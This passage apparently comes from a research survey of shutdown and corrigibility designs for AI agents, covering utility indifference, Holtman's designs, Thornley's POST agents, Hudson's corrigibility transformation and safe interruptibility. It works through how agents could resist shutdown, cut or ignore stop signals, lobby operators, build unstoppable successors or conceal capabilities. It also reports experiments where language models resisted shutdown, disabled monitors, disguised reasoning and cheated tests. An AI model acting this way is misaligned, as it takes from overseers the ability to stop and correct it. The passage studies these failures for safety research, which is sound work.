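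When the bad agent is worth −50, it deceives the operator under this definition. It copies the good agents so that she will leave it on, and she does, as she would if she had seen that it was good. When it is worth −100, it behaves the same way but she switches it off, so it doesn't count as deceiving her, even though she puts the chance that it is bad at 10% in both cases. The definition therefore leaves out failed attempts and any change in her confidence that is too small to change what she does.

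Requiring intention leaves out systems that mislead people without adapting their behaviour to do so. Deceptive inflation, as Lang and colleagues define it, doesn't require intention. On the other hand, the definition doesn't require harm, so it seems to cover the helpful agent that mislabels a computer to learn its user's preference.

Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to screen policies during training, rejecting any that deceived. In one of their two small games, an agent reports a number to someone who bets on it, and one time in ten the agent would gain by misreporting. Screening produced an honest agent that still helped the other player. The agent learned nothing under an older method, which trains it as though it couldn't influence the other player, because it could score only by influencing the bet. But to screen a policy, their program must compare each player's beliefs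 with the truth in every possible situation in the game.

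## Utility indifference and the reading of the stop button

The agent in the off-switch game waits because it shares the human's goal and treats her decision to press the button as evidence about that goal. An agent with a badly specified goal may have no such reason to wait. Utility indifference is a proposal for this case that leaves the agent's goal alone and adds a reward on shutdown, set so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a button press. It doesn't require the human to know what the agent's action is worth or the agent to share her goal, but it does depend on how the agent learns that she has pressed the button.

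### Paying the agent for stopping

The idea comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned on humanity. A capable AI would take control of the detonator before defecting. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as highly as successful defection, it would have no reason to do so, and nobody would need to understand the rest of its goals.

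Soares and colleagues study utility indifference in a model where the agent takes a first action a₁, makes an observation o, and takes a second action a₂. Some observations belong to a set called Press. The designers have a normal utility Uₙ, a first attempt at writing down what they want, and a shutdown utility Uₛ, which rewards shutting down properly.

Simply switching from Uₙ to Uₛ after a press gives the agent a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose carrying on has utility 10, shutting down after a press has utility c, and the chance of a press is 20%. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 8 + 0.2c. If it can rule out a press but loses 1 unit of utility by doing so, it gets 9, so it does this whenever c is below 5. If it can make a press certain, it gets c, so it does that whenever c is above 10. The safe range for c narrows as the loss from preventing a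 press shrinks. With a loss of 0.1, c has to be at least 9.5, and only c = 10 is safe for every possible loss.

A designer can't fix c in advance, because the value of carrying on changes. An agent that wins the lottery suddenly has more to lose from a press. Soares and colleagues therefore adapt a technique from Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, and let the payment depend on the first action. The agent's utility is Uₙ if o is not in Press and Uₛ + f(a₁) if it is, where

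f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | o ∉ Press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | o ∈ Press; a₁]

The first term pays the agent what it would have expected without a press, and the second takes away what it expects to get from shutting down. If p is the probability of a press after a₁, the expected utility of a₁ is

(1 − p) E[Uₙ | o ∉ Press; a₁] + p (E[Uₛ | o ∈ Press; a₁] + f(a₁)) = E[Uₙ | o ∉ Press; a₁]

The probability p no longer appears in the agent's expected utility, so the agent won't give up any normal utility to change p. Until it observes a press, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises Uₙ and is sure that no press will come. Once it observes a press, f(a₁) is a constant that the second action can't affect, so the agent maximises Uₛ.

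### Presses that never arrive

Press is a set of the agent's observations, not the human's act of pressing the button. An agent that misses the human's signal therefore keeps pursuing Uₙ, and one that receives a forged signal shuts down. Neither case contradicts the theorems, which depend only on what the agent observes or expects to observe.

The agent also has little reason to keep the signal reliable. If the human's presses are unrelated to anything that Uₙ measures, E[Uₙ | o ∉ Press; a₁] is the same with a working wire as with a broken one. The agent won't use any resources to repair the wire or to keep out forgeries, so it fails the criterion that a corrigible agent should tend to repair its safety measures. The digital signatures in the ShutdownMod tests defend against forged stop requests, but an indifferent agent would not maintain the software that checks them.

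If the presses are related to what Uₙ measures, the agent may do better by cutting the wire. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent finds a harmful loophole in its goal. Uₙ doesn't count the harm, and gives 20 for exploiting the loophole and 10 for ordinary work. The human notices 90% of such exploits and presses the button. If the wire works, nearly all the cases without a press are ordinary work, and the agent's expected utility is (0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 20)/0.91, or about 10.1. If the wire is cut, no press arrives and the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, so the agent would give up almost 0.9 units of utility to cut it.

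This is a version of the incentive Soares and colleagues describe to remove anything that presses the button after what Uₙ counts as good news. The failure is serious because a loophole that Uₙ rates highly is just the kind of thing the button is for. Indifference to the *probability* of a press doesn't prevent this failure, because cutting the wire also changes which cases go into the average.

### Throwing away the evidence in a press

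Even if the agent reads the stop button without error and its goal counts every harm correctly, it can badly misjudge its first action. Suppose a risky action is worth 10 if conditions are safe and −100 if they are dangerous, and the chance of danger is 10%. The human can see the danger and presses the button in nine out of ten dangerous cases, but never in a safe one. Her press comes too late to undo the first action. The action's true expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent should do nothing, which is worth 0.

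The indifferent agent averages only over the cases without a press. These have a total probability of 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91, and only 0.01 of that is dangerous. It therefore values the action at (0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 100)/0.91, or about 8.8, and takes it. The agent's beliefs are correct, including its belief that danger has a 10% chance, but its utility function rewards it after a press as though the press carried no information.

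The better the human sees, the worse this error becomes:

| Share of dangers she catches | Chance of danger, given no press | Value the agent puts on the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −1 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 8.8 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 |

If the human caught every danger, the agent would take the action even at a 99% chance of danger. Perfect observation by the human, which makes the agent safe in the off-switch game, therefore makes it reckless under utility indifference.

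Soares and colleagues show that the agent may also cause button presses itself. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so building the arm is worth 10. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that its programmers would press the button. Soares and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news", and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it.

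### A button that sometimes fails

One repair is to compare only cases in which the human pressed the button. Armstrong's original construction already does this by making the agent indifferent to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that is independent of everything before it. If the measurement decides whether the detonator works, the compensation compares worlds that share the same history up to the measurement, including the human's decision to press.

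The post *indifference utility functions* applies this to a button that changes the agent's utility from u to v, but fails with some small probability. The compensation is

C = E(u | press, change fails) − E(v | press, change succeeds)

A press that works is now worth as much to the agent as a press that fails. In the example above, every press comes in a dangerous case, so the agent values those cases at −100. Its expected utility for the risky action is 0.09 × (−100) + 0.91 × 8.8, or about −1, so it does nothing. The other two errors also disappear. The small arm is worth 5, the same as watching the coin, and the agent with the loophole expects 11 whether or not it cuts the wire.

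The button's failures have to be independent of whether the case is dangerous. Suppose the human also presses by mistake in one out of ten safe cases, so half of all presses come in safe cases. If the button is nine times as likely to fail in a safe case as in a dangerous one, nine out of ten failed presses come in safe cases. The agent then values a press at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 instead of the correct −45, and values the risky action at about 6.9.

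The button must also have a real chance of failing. Armstrong warns that if the AI works out that one of the two outcomes is impossible, the correction divides zero by zero. This is one reason to prefer a quantum measurement to an event that merely looks random to the designers.

Even with independent failures, the agent only loses its incentive to cut the wire. It still gains nothing by repairing the wire, and it plans as though presses never take effect. It will start a year-long project today even if it expects a press tomorrow.

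*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a related design with an odder side effect. Very rarely, a random event presses the button or blocks it from going down, and only those cases count towards the agent's reward. The agent can't tell an automatic press from a human one, so it responds to both, but it gains nothing by influencing the human. If the two random events are equally likely and the agent can see that the human is about to press the button, it will spend half its effort preparing for the case where the button is blocked.

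### Whose beliefs set the payment

These formulas use the agent's own expectations. Armstrong's 2017 paper assumes that the agent knows the true model of its world, but adds that if it doesn't, the designers must still build the correction from the agent's beliefs.

Suppose carrying on is actually worth 10, but the agent believes it is worth 14. If its designers correctly calculate the compensation for a button press as 10, the agent expects a press to leave it 4 worse off. With a 20% chance of a press, it would give up as much as 0.8 to prevent one. If the compensation is based on the agent's own estimate, it is 14, and the agent is indifferent again. Similarly, Armstrong notes that the agent's belief that it can't influence the random events matters more than whether it actually can.

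So a false belief needn't give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, but it can still lead to a bad first action. An agent that puts the chance of danger at 5% instead of 10% values the risky action at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so it takes the action even with the random-failure correction. It remains indifferent to the button press that follows.

The timing of the estimate matters too. The compensation in Carey's games could fail because it covered only the utility the agent would expect after reaching the button. Carey suggests setting the compensation to the utility the agent would expect from avoiding shutdown altogether.

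Designers could instead change the agent's beliefs so that it considers a button press impossible. According to *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, this has the same effect but makes the AI believe impossible things. An AI that worked out what its designers had done might decide that the false belief made it less effective and restore the original one.

### Holtman's designs

Koen Holtman has developed indifference furthest, for agents that act over many steps. In the main example in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019), an agent runs a car factory. Each petrol car is worth 2 before people press a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. The agent can divert some production into lobbying people to press the button later. Without a correction it does so, and if lobbying is effective enough, nobody presses the button during the simulation's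 25 steps.

Holtman's correction is the value of continuing under the old reward minus the value of continuing under the new one, both calculated from the state of the world when the button is pressed. That state includes any danger, so the correction doesn't discard the evidence the press provides. In the simulations, the agent stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power shown.

The correction from Soares and colleagues did much worse. Its formula averages over cases without a press, so it is undefined when the agent can predict a press with certainty. Holtman's simulated agent routinely made such predictions. When Holtman replaced the undefined values with zero, the agent lobbied much as it had with no correction. Holtman also simulated a gamble that either doubled production for one step or produced nothing and triggered an arm that pressed the button. The agent with the older correction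 gambled even with a 30% chance of winning, while the agent with Holtman's correction refused when the chance was below 50%.

This better treatment of evidence requires a strong assumption about observation. In Holtman's model, whether someone has pressed the button is a function of the true world state, and the agent's reward function reads it directly. Holtman acknowledges that a realistic agent observes the world only partially and imperfectly, but assumes for the proofs that the sensors "do what they say they do".

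The later designs also rely on accurate input. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaces the button with a terminal through which authorised people can upload a new reward function. As long as the terminal is undamaged, the signal that reaches the agent equals the last upload. Under a further condition on how well the terminal is shielded, Holtman proves that the agent is indifferent to "who or what controls" the future signals. This removes its motive to manipulate its operators, but it would be equally indifferent to an intruder at the terminal. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, has the agent find the best action in an altered model of the world and then take that action in the real one. The basic model is again an MDP, in which the agent's policy takes the state itself as input.

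Holtman's most useful answer to the problem of lost signals is to have an operations centre keep sending the agent a signed message that permits it to continue, and to have the agent treat a missing message as a press of the stop button. A cut wire then stops the agent instead of leaving it running. To keep going against its operators' wishes, the agent would have to steal the signing key or break the encryption. The drawback is that a network fault also stops the agent, which is acceptable for a car factory but perhaps not for an agent flying an aircraft.

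Under utility indifference, disabling the stop button has no value in itself, but the agent also has no reason to avoid it, so any side benefit can lead the agent to disable the button. In Holtman's simulations, the agent was willing to disable the button if doing so left car production unchanged, and preferred to if doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends making the button physically hard to tamper with.

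### Successors, sabotage and the meaning of "off"

Soares and colleagues think another failure is harder to fix. Suppose an agent writes the software for the heavy machinery on a construction site. Leaving out the code that makes the machines stop would raise the agent's normal utility by 0.01 and lower its shutdown utility, Uₛ, by 1,000. But f(a₁) would rise by 1,000.01 to compensate, so the agent would gain 0.01 even if someone pressed the button. It therefore leaves the code out.

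Holtman attributes part of this result to the model, which puts the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. An agent that could lose its reward function would have a reason to protect it, including the part about shutdown. That is a fair reply about the agent's own code, but not about the machinery it builds. With the correction alone, Holtman's agent was indifferent to whether a second assembly line could be stopped. Holtman added a large penalty for any situation in which the agent could no longer achieve a minimum reward after the stop button was pressed, and the agent then chose the stoppable line. But the penalty doesn't cover a line that makes only petrol engines, because the reward after a press counts only finished cars. For that case, Holtman expects that capable agents will usually want to keep control of what they build, which is plausible but unproved.

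Armstrong's 2017 paper finds that an agent with an exact correction would be content to delete itself and hand over to a successor that ignores the button. Rewarding the agent slightly more when the change to its goal will go well gives it a reason to preserve the arrangement, but also distorts its behavior beforehand.

The correction can even reward sabotage. Because it subtracts the value of carrying on under the shutdown reward, the agent gains if that value looks low. *Utility indifference*, a page about an earlier variant, warns generally against putting a negative sign in front of a utility function. Holtman found a concrete case in which a simulated agent built a device that would wreck electric car production if it ever detected an agent running purely on the shutdown reward. No such agent existed, so the device never went off, but it lowered the subtracted value in the agent's calculation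 and so increased the correction. Holtman then changed the calculation so that the device would have nothing to detect.

Someone also has to write Uₛ. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if someone presses the button when it has half finished a building. Halting all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down would mean staying partly active for days. Holtman replies that Uₛ need only make the agent accept a new normal utility, which people can write once they know the situation. This seems right, though it makes the scheme depend even more on the channel that carries the new instructions.

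Holtman claims to have solved the main problems that Soares and colleagues left open, given conditions on the agent and its environment. Holtman later found, however, an agent that provably meets every requirement on the list and may still lobby for other reasons. Soares and colleagues suspected that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, and Elliott Thornley has since tried giving agents incomplete preferences instead.

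## Shutdown designs based on incomplete preferences and transformed goals

Utility indifference keeps the agent as a utility maximiser but corrects its utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the problem already arises when the agent has any preference between being switched off and continuing to run.

In 2024 Thornley proved a theorem, which Thorstad restates, about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. According to the theorem, the agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to get when nobody presses the button to what it expects when somebody does, and reliably tries to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

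Most of the proof's six assumptions are standard, such as transitive preferences. The least standard is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. U and P are the agent's own predictions, so an agent that predicts badly behaves the same way. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Thornley's theorems also show that patience and the ability to discriminate between options, which make an agent useful, can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

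### What a request changes

Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to stop. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to dropping it, and still drop it when told to. A request could change the agent's behaviour because it changes the agent's beliefs, or because the agent cares about doing what people ask.

The first of these depends on what the human can see. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if there is a catastrophe, which it thinks has a 0.1% chance, and values being off at 0. If people request shutdown in 90% of catastrophic cases and 1% of the others, a request raises the chance of catastrophe to about 8%, and the agent then values staying on at about −73. But if people can't see the danger and request shutdown in 1% of all cases, a request is no evidence of catastrophe, and the agent still values staying on at about 9.

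An agent that cares about respecting requests would violate the assumption about tampering. Thornley argues that training a reliable aversion to tampering would be hard. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, a claim that needs a separate argument. Like the objection to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, Thorstad's reply weakens the prediction of disaster but leaves the design problem unsolved.

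Experiments suggest that whether a language model resists shutdown depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to accept shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Telling it that this took priority over every other instruction cut the rate to 2%. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind eliminated resistance by explaining how to comply. They also eliminated it by telling the model that it was being shut down because the operators were going to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one, which should have alarmed a model that strongly valued its own survival. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues tested only one task, and that continuing it did no harm.

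The more recent ShutdownMod tests show how models misread requests. On the command-line tasks, 39% of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few used the signature check that could have shown whether the request was genuine. In the recorded developer sessions, the most common stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi K3, told to stop because its token budget was nearly used up, decided to hurry and apply its fix before the budget ran out. In 77% of the non-compliant responses from runs without signatures, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

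Biyani and colleagues point out that their method only tests what an agent does after a request arrives. An agent that talked its operator out of making a request would score as fully compliant. The designs below are mainly meant to remove the incentive to dissuade the operator.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference between U and P. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens while the agent runs, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. For example, a POST agent that makes paperclips prefers making 5 paperclips in two timesteps to making 3 in two timesteps, but has no preference between either of these and making 4 in one timestep.

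An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If someone improved one option by one paperclip, an indifferent agent would choose that option, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences can still lack a preference. In behavioural terms, an agent that lacks a preference between two options chooses between them at random.

Choosing at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be bad enough. But outside simple training environments, an agent rarely knows how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries over lengths. In Thornley's main example, resisting uses up one paperclip and makes it likely that the agent runs for a second step:

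| | Chance of running one step | Paperclips if so | Chance of running two steps | Paperclips if so | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. The POST agent instead compares the options one length at a time. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it runs for one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it runs for two. Resisting would only raise the chance of the longer run, and the agent doesn't prefer longer runs. Thornley assumes that a competent agent won't sacrifice anything to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, and calls this property neutrality. Similarly, someone with no preference between ice cream flavours won't bribe the seller to bias a wheel that picks the flavour. So the agent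 allows shutdown.

With a few more assumptions, the agent maximises a weighted sum of its expected utilities at each length, and its actions can't change the weights. With equal weights, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent behaves as though it were certain that it couldn't affect how long it runs, but it doesn't need to believe anything false.

### What the agent has to believe

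The argument requires the agent to give every possible run length some chance, whichever option it picks. If it were certain that resisting would work, the lotteries for resisting and not resisting would no longer cover the same lengths, and it might resist at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent never assigns any length zero probability, because later evidence could never raise that probability.

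Resisting must also lower the agent's score at one length or more, and raise it at none. This usually holds, since resisting takes time and energy, but it can fail when the agent is unsure how powerful it is. Suppose the agent can't observe its power directly, but if it resists and is still running at the second step, it takes this as evidence that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. Resisting then scores 0 + 10, against 4 for not resisting, so the agent resists.

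Thornley expects such cases to do little harm. The agent would hardly resist, because surviving after little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power than surviving after more. In Thornley's version of the example, this slight resistance lowers the chance of early shutdown only from 90% to 89.99%.

A neutral agent may also "manage the news", as agents do under utility indifference. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent's third step is worth $3 or nothing, and people will probably shut the agent down before that step if it is worth $3. The agent can build a robot beforehand that will resist shutdown in that case. The robot raises the agent's expected total for a three-step run from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves its total for a two-step run unchanged, so the agent builds it if doing so is free. Thornley notes that the agent won't build the robot if it costs $1. But an agent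 that gives the two run lengths equal weight would still build it for 40 cents, so anyone relying on this reply has to make such precautions expensive enough.

### Whether misleading the operator counts as a cost

Hiding something from an operator counts as costly resistance only if it uses up something the agent values. When concealment takes extra work, a neutral agent won't conceal what it does. In one of Thornley's examples, the agent can build a robot secretly, with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or build it in plain view with slightly less work and a 99% chance of immediate shutdown, and it chooses to build in plain view.

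But misleading someone often takes little effort. A false log entry takes no longer to write than a true one, and leaving something out takes less time. Suppose writing a full report would leave the agent with 0.1 fewer paperclips and would show the operator why she should shut the agent down. At every trajectory length, the agent gets 0.1 more paperclips by staying silent, so it says nothing. It has no preference for avoiding shutdown, but the operator learns no more than she would from an agent that had one. Thornley suggests also training agents to dislike resisting shutdown, since even a weak dislike gives them another reason not to resist. A similar dislike of misleading people would help here, if the training covered omissions.

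Whether a neutral agent allows shutdown can also depend on whether it receives the stop signal. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, so that neutral agents will still avoid being hit by cars. Under this definition, a car accident doesn't change the length of the trajectory, so a trash-collecting robot will give up some work to avoid one. But if an operator sends the signal, sees that it hasn't arrived, and pulls out the plug, that doesn't count as shutdown either, so the robot would give up some work to protect its power supply. To prevent this, the definition of the signal would have to include every method of shutdown that the operators might fall back on.

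### The price of neutrality

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents less useful. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents towards POST in small gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares collecting coins and can press a button to get more steps. In Thorstad's example, an ordinary agent presses the button, gets five steps instead of two, and collects both coins. The POST agent presses it only some of the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

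Thorstad compares the POST agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid their taxes. Thornley, who had discussed a similar case, answers that such reasoning goes wrong only for someone who prefers one outcome to the other, as the taxpayer prefers staying out of jail. The POST agent has no such preference between trajectories of different lengths. This reply defends the agent's consistency but doesn't make the agent more useful.

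Thornley's own example shows how large the loss can be. An agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it adds another $100. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown before then from 1% to 99%, so the user gets only $3 on average if the agent steals, compared with $100 if it earns the money legally. The agent still steals, because stealing yields $1 more whether or not it is shut down before the next step.

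Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about theft. That seems a reasonable tradeoff if they notice the theft, as the 99% figure assumes, but if they can't see it, the agent still steals and nobody corrects it. Neutral agents can still make long-term investments, such as giving up $1 now for $3 later, so this drawback is limited to cases where the agent's behaviour affects how long people let it run. Those include most cases in which a human employee would behave well to keep an employer's trust.

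### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also objects that a POST agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Hudson's alternative rewrites almost any goal so that the agent accepts changes to it, including shutdown.

The designer first gives the agent a free way to refuse updates, so that every action comes in an accepting and a refusing version. The agent then predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if it refused all updates. It receives that prediction as an immediate reward, whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. It cares about nothing beyond this reward:

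reward = Q(state, action while refusing) + δ if it accepts

Here Q is the predicted total reward under the original goal. Suppose reaching a target is worth 10, and the path crosses a tile that sends a shutdown request 90% of the time. A detour to a button that disables the tile costs 1. With δ = 0.5, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
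| Go directly, accept requests | 1 | 10.5 |
| Disable the tile, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile, accept requests | 9 | 9.5 |

The transformed agent goes directly to the target and accepts a shutdown request if one comes. Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that doesn't value its own preservation, and that the transformed agent performs as well as the original agent until the first request arrives.

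The proof assumes that refusing would work. Suppose the agent thinks its operators would override a refusal with probability r. Going directly is then worth 10 − 9r under the original goal, and the transformed agent takes the detour if r is above about 11%. The designers therefore have to provide a refusal option that the agent believes would work, and rely on the bonus to stop the agent from using it.

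The transformation covers only updates that arrive through channels the designers have designated, so the agent also has to recognise those channels. In Hudson's first gridworld, the agent was meant to accept shutdown from one tile and disable another that was not an authorised source. An agent that mistook one for the other would resist its operators. If blocking the channel carries no penalty, the agent has no reason not to block it, so Hudson recommends attaching at least a small penalty to any disruption.

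Hudson extends the theorem to partial observability in a few lines, by treating the agent's beliefs as part of the state and applying the original theorem. The agent may be uncertain about everything in its environment, provided it fully observes its own goal. The extension covers the agent's uncertainty, but a human who doesn't notice a problem still won't send an update. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

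In 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted shutdown about 90% of the time, as often as the tile sent a request. None of the alternatives reached 10%. Another experiment rewarded agents for picking fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would stop them picking it. Agents that couldn't refuse the update learned to avoid being seen, picking an average of 5.2 unripe fruits where nobody was watching and only 0.3 under supervision.

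Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they meant to cheat. When the models knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost none. The models still cheated in 92% of cases, and the monitor caught nearly all of those cases. The models were given the goal in a prompt rather than trained on it, so the result is weaker evidence about what training would produce.

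### An agent that wants to be off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests making shutdown the agent's main goal, an idea that Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had also explored. The agent does useful work only as a second-best, because it can't reach its off switch. The switch sits between two sandboxes, which are barriers that restrict what software can do. The inner sandbox is weak enough that an agent with any worrying capability could break out and press the switch, while the outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. For example, designers worried about unrestricted web access could set up a website that shuts the agent down as soon as the agent visits it.

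Conitzer argues that other approaches need people to judge correctly when to shut an agent down, and then to do it. In this design, the agent shuts itself down if it escapes an inner sandbox, so nobody has to observe its capabilities while it runs. But the designers have to judge in advance how capable an agent must be to escape. Suppose capability is a single number, agents become dangerous at 8, and they can escape the inner sandbox at 5. If developers build agents at 4, 6 and 9 in turn, the second agent's shutdown warns them not to build the third. If they go straight from 4 to 9, they don't get that warning. They also don't get it if they misjudge the sandbox and escaping actually requires a capability of 7, because the second agent won't escape.

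Conitzer's informal theorem has four general conditions. For every dangerous level of capability, there must be a lower level sufficient to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an agent between those two levels, that agent must press the switch immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger agents. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The last may be the hardest to meet, since a company whose agent keeps switching itself off could strengthen the inner sandbox instead.

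An agent that wants to keep running has a reason to hide its capabilities in an ordinary test. The main attraction of designing an agent to seek shutdown is that it has a reason to reveal them instead. It might get itself shut down by a trick that needs no dangerous capability, but that would cause only a false alarm and some lost work. It would be worse if the agent found a destructive way to get itself shut down, or spent time changing the world to make sure its plan worked. If its operators also shut down agents that look dangerous, it would have a reason to look dangerous, and perhaps to be dangerous.

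Conitzer also describes a version in which people promise to shut the agent down once it has done a reasonable job on some other task. This version again requires a human to observe the work accurately, because the agent can get itself shut down by making poor work look good.

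## Safe interruptibility when states look alike to the learner

The designs discussed so far change an agent's objective. An agent that learns by reinforcement may also learn from being interrupted. If people keep stopping it during one kind of job, and it receives no reward while stopped, it may learn to avoid the job or to keep people from stopping it. A learning agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not change the policy it ends up with.

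*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these rescues as part of the job, going outside earns only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay in and sort. Its owners wanted it to go outside, and their reward function was correct, but their interventions changed the task.

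### The definition

Orseau and Armstrong's idea is to impose the interruption on the agent's behaviour, so that it looks as if the agent had chosen to act differently for a while. An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function I takes the agent's history h, meaning everything it has done and observed, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt. The interruption policy π_INT is what the agent does while interrupted, such as stopping all motion. The third part is a sequence of probabilities θₜ that rises towards 1. An agent with its own policy π then acts according to

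INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

θₜ is not the probability that someone presses the button. It is part of the agent, and limits how reliably the agent obeys a press that has reached it. The agent deliberately ignores some presses early on, because the proofs require it to try every action in every state again and again, and an agent that always stopped in some state would never learn what its other actions do there. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is θₜ = 1 − c/log t, with c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent still ignores about one press in fourteen after a million steps. A smaller c makes it more obedient but slows its learning in the states where people stop it.

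A policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence θₜ rising to 1 that makes π optimal in the limit. Optimal here means that, from whatever point the interrupted agent has reached, following π with no further interruptions has as much value as following the best possible policy. The agent should end up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

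### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then carrying on. Suppose the action earns r and leads to state s′. With a learning rate α, Q-learning makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

and Sarsa makes the update

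Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Q-learning updates its estimates using the maximum value over all the actions the agent could take next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action a′ it actually takes. If someone interrupts the agent in s′, a′ is the forced action, and its low value feeds back into Sarsa's estimate for the action that led there. Q-learning's update doesn't depend on the forced action.

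In Orseau and Armstrong's example, the discount factor is 0.5. An agent earns 1 per step by moving between two states, or 0.9 per step by staying in the first. People interrupt it only in the second state, where the forced action earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying 1.8, and Q-learning learns to keep moving. If the agent obeys at least half the interruptions, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Drawing the next action a′ in Sarsa's update from the agent's own policy, instead of using the forced action, fixes this. Armstrong shows that this change amounts to a corrective reward, as in utility indifference.

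Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Q-learning result to any rule that replaces the agent's actions, even one that inspects the agent's whole policy first. They tested several algorithms in a gridworld where the agent can disable its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning or the repaired Sarsa left the switch alone. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did those trained with an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward. In a second gridworld, the agent could drink whisky that made most of its later moves random. The Q-learning and repaired Sarsa agents drank it, while the ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategy agents avoided it. An algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to the agent's own controls, unless the designers can make it treat the two differently.

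The guarantee therefore covers particular learning algorithms, not agents in general. Arbital, a wiki with pages on AI alignment, notes that the result doesn't solve the general problem of AI systems preventing their own shutdown, contrary to some press coverage. An agent that plans with a good model of its surroundings could work out what the button does before anyone pressed it.

### What may trigger an interruption

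The initiation function takes only the agent's own history as input. In the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa, it takes only the current state, which the agent observes perfectly. Langlois and Everitt's override likewise depends only on the state and the agent's policy. Neither model covers a human who stops the agent because of something the agent can't see.

If the agent observes the operator's button press, the press is part of the agent's history, and she can have any reason for it. Orseau and Armstrong mention an operator with a remote control and a digitally signed message. But observing the press changes what the theorem guarantees. Her presses are now part of the environment, so a future without interruptions is one in which they keep arriving but no longer force the agent to do anything. The theorem doesn't cover a future in which she goes home and the presses stop.

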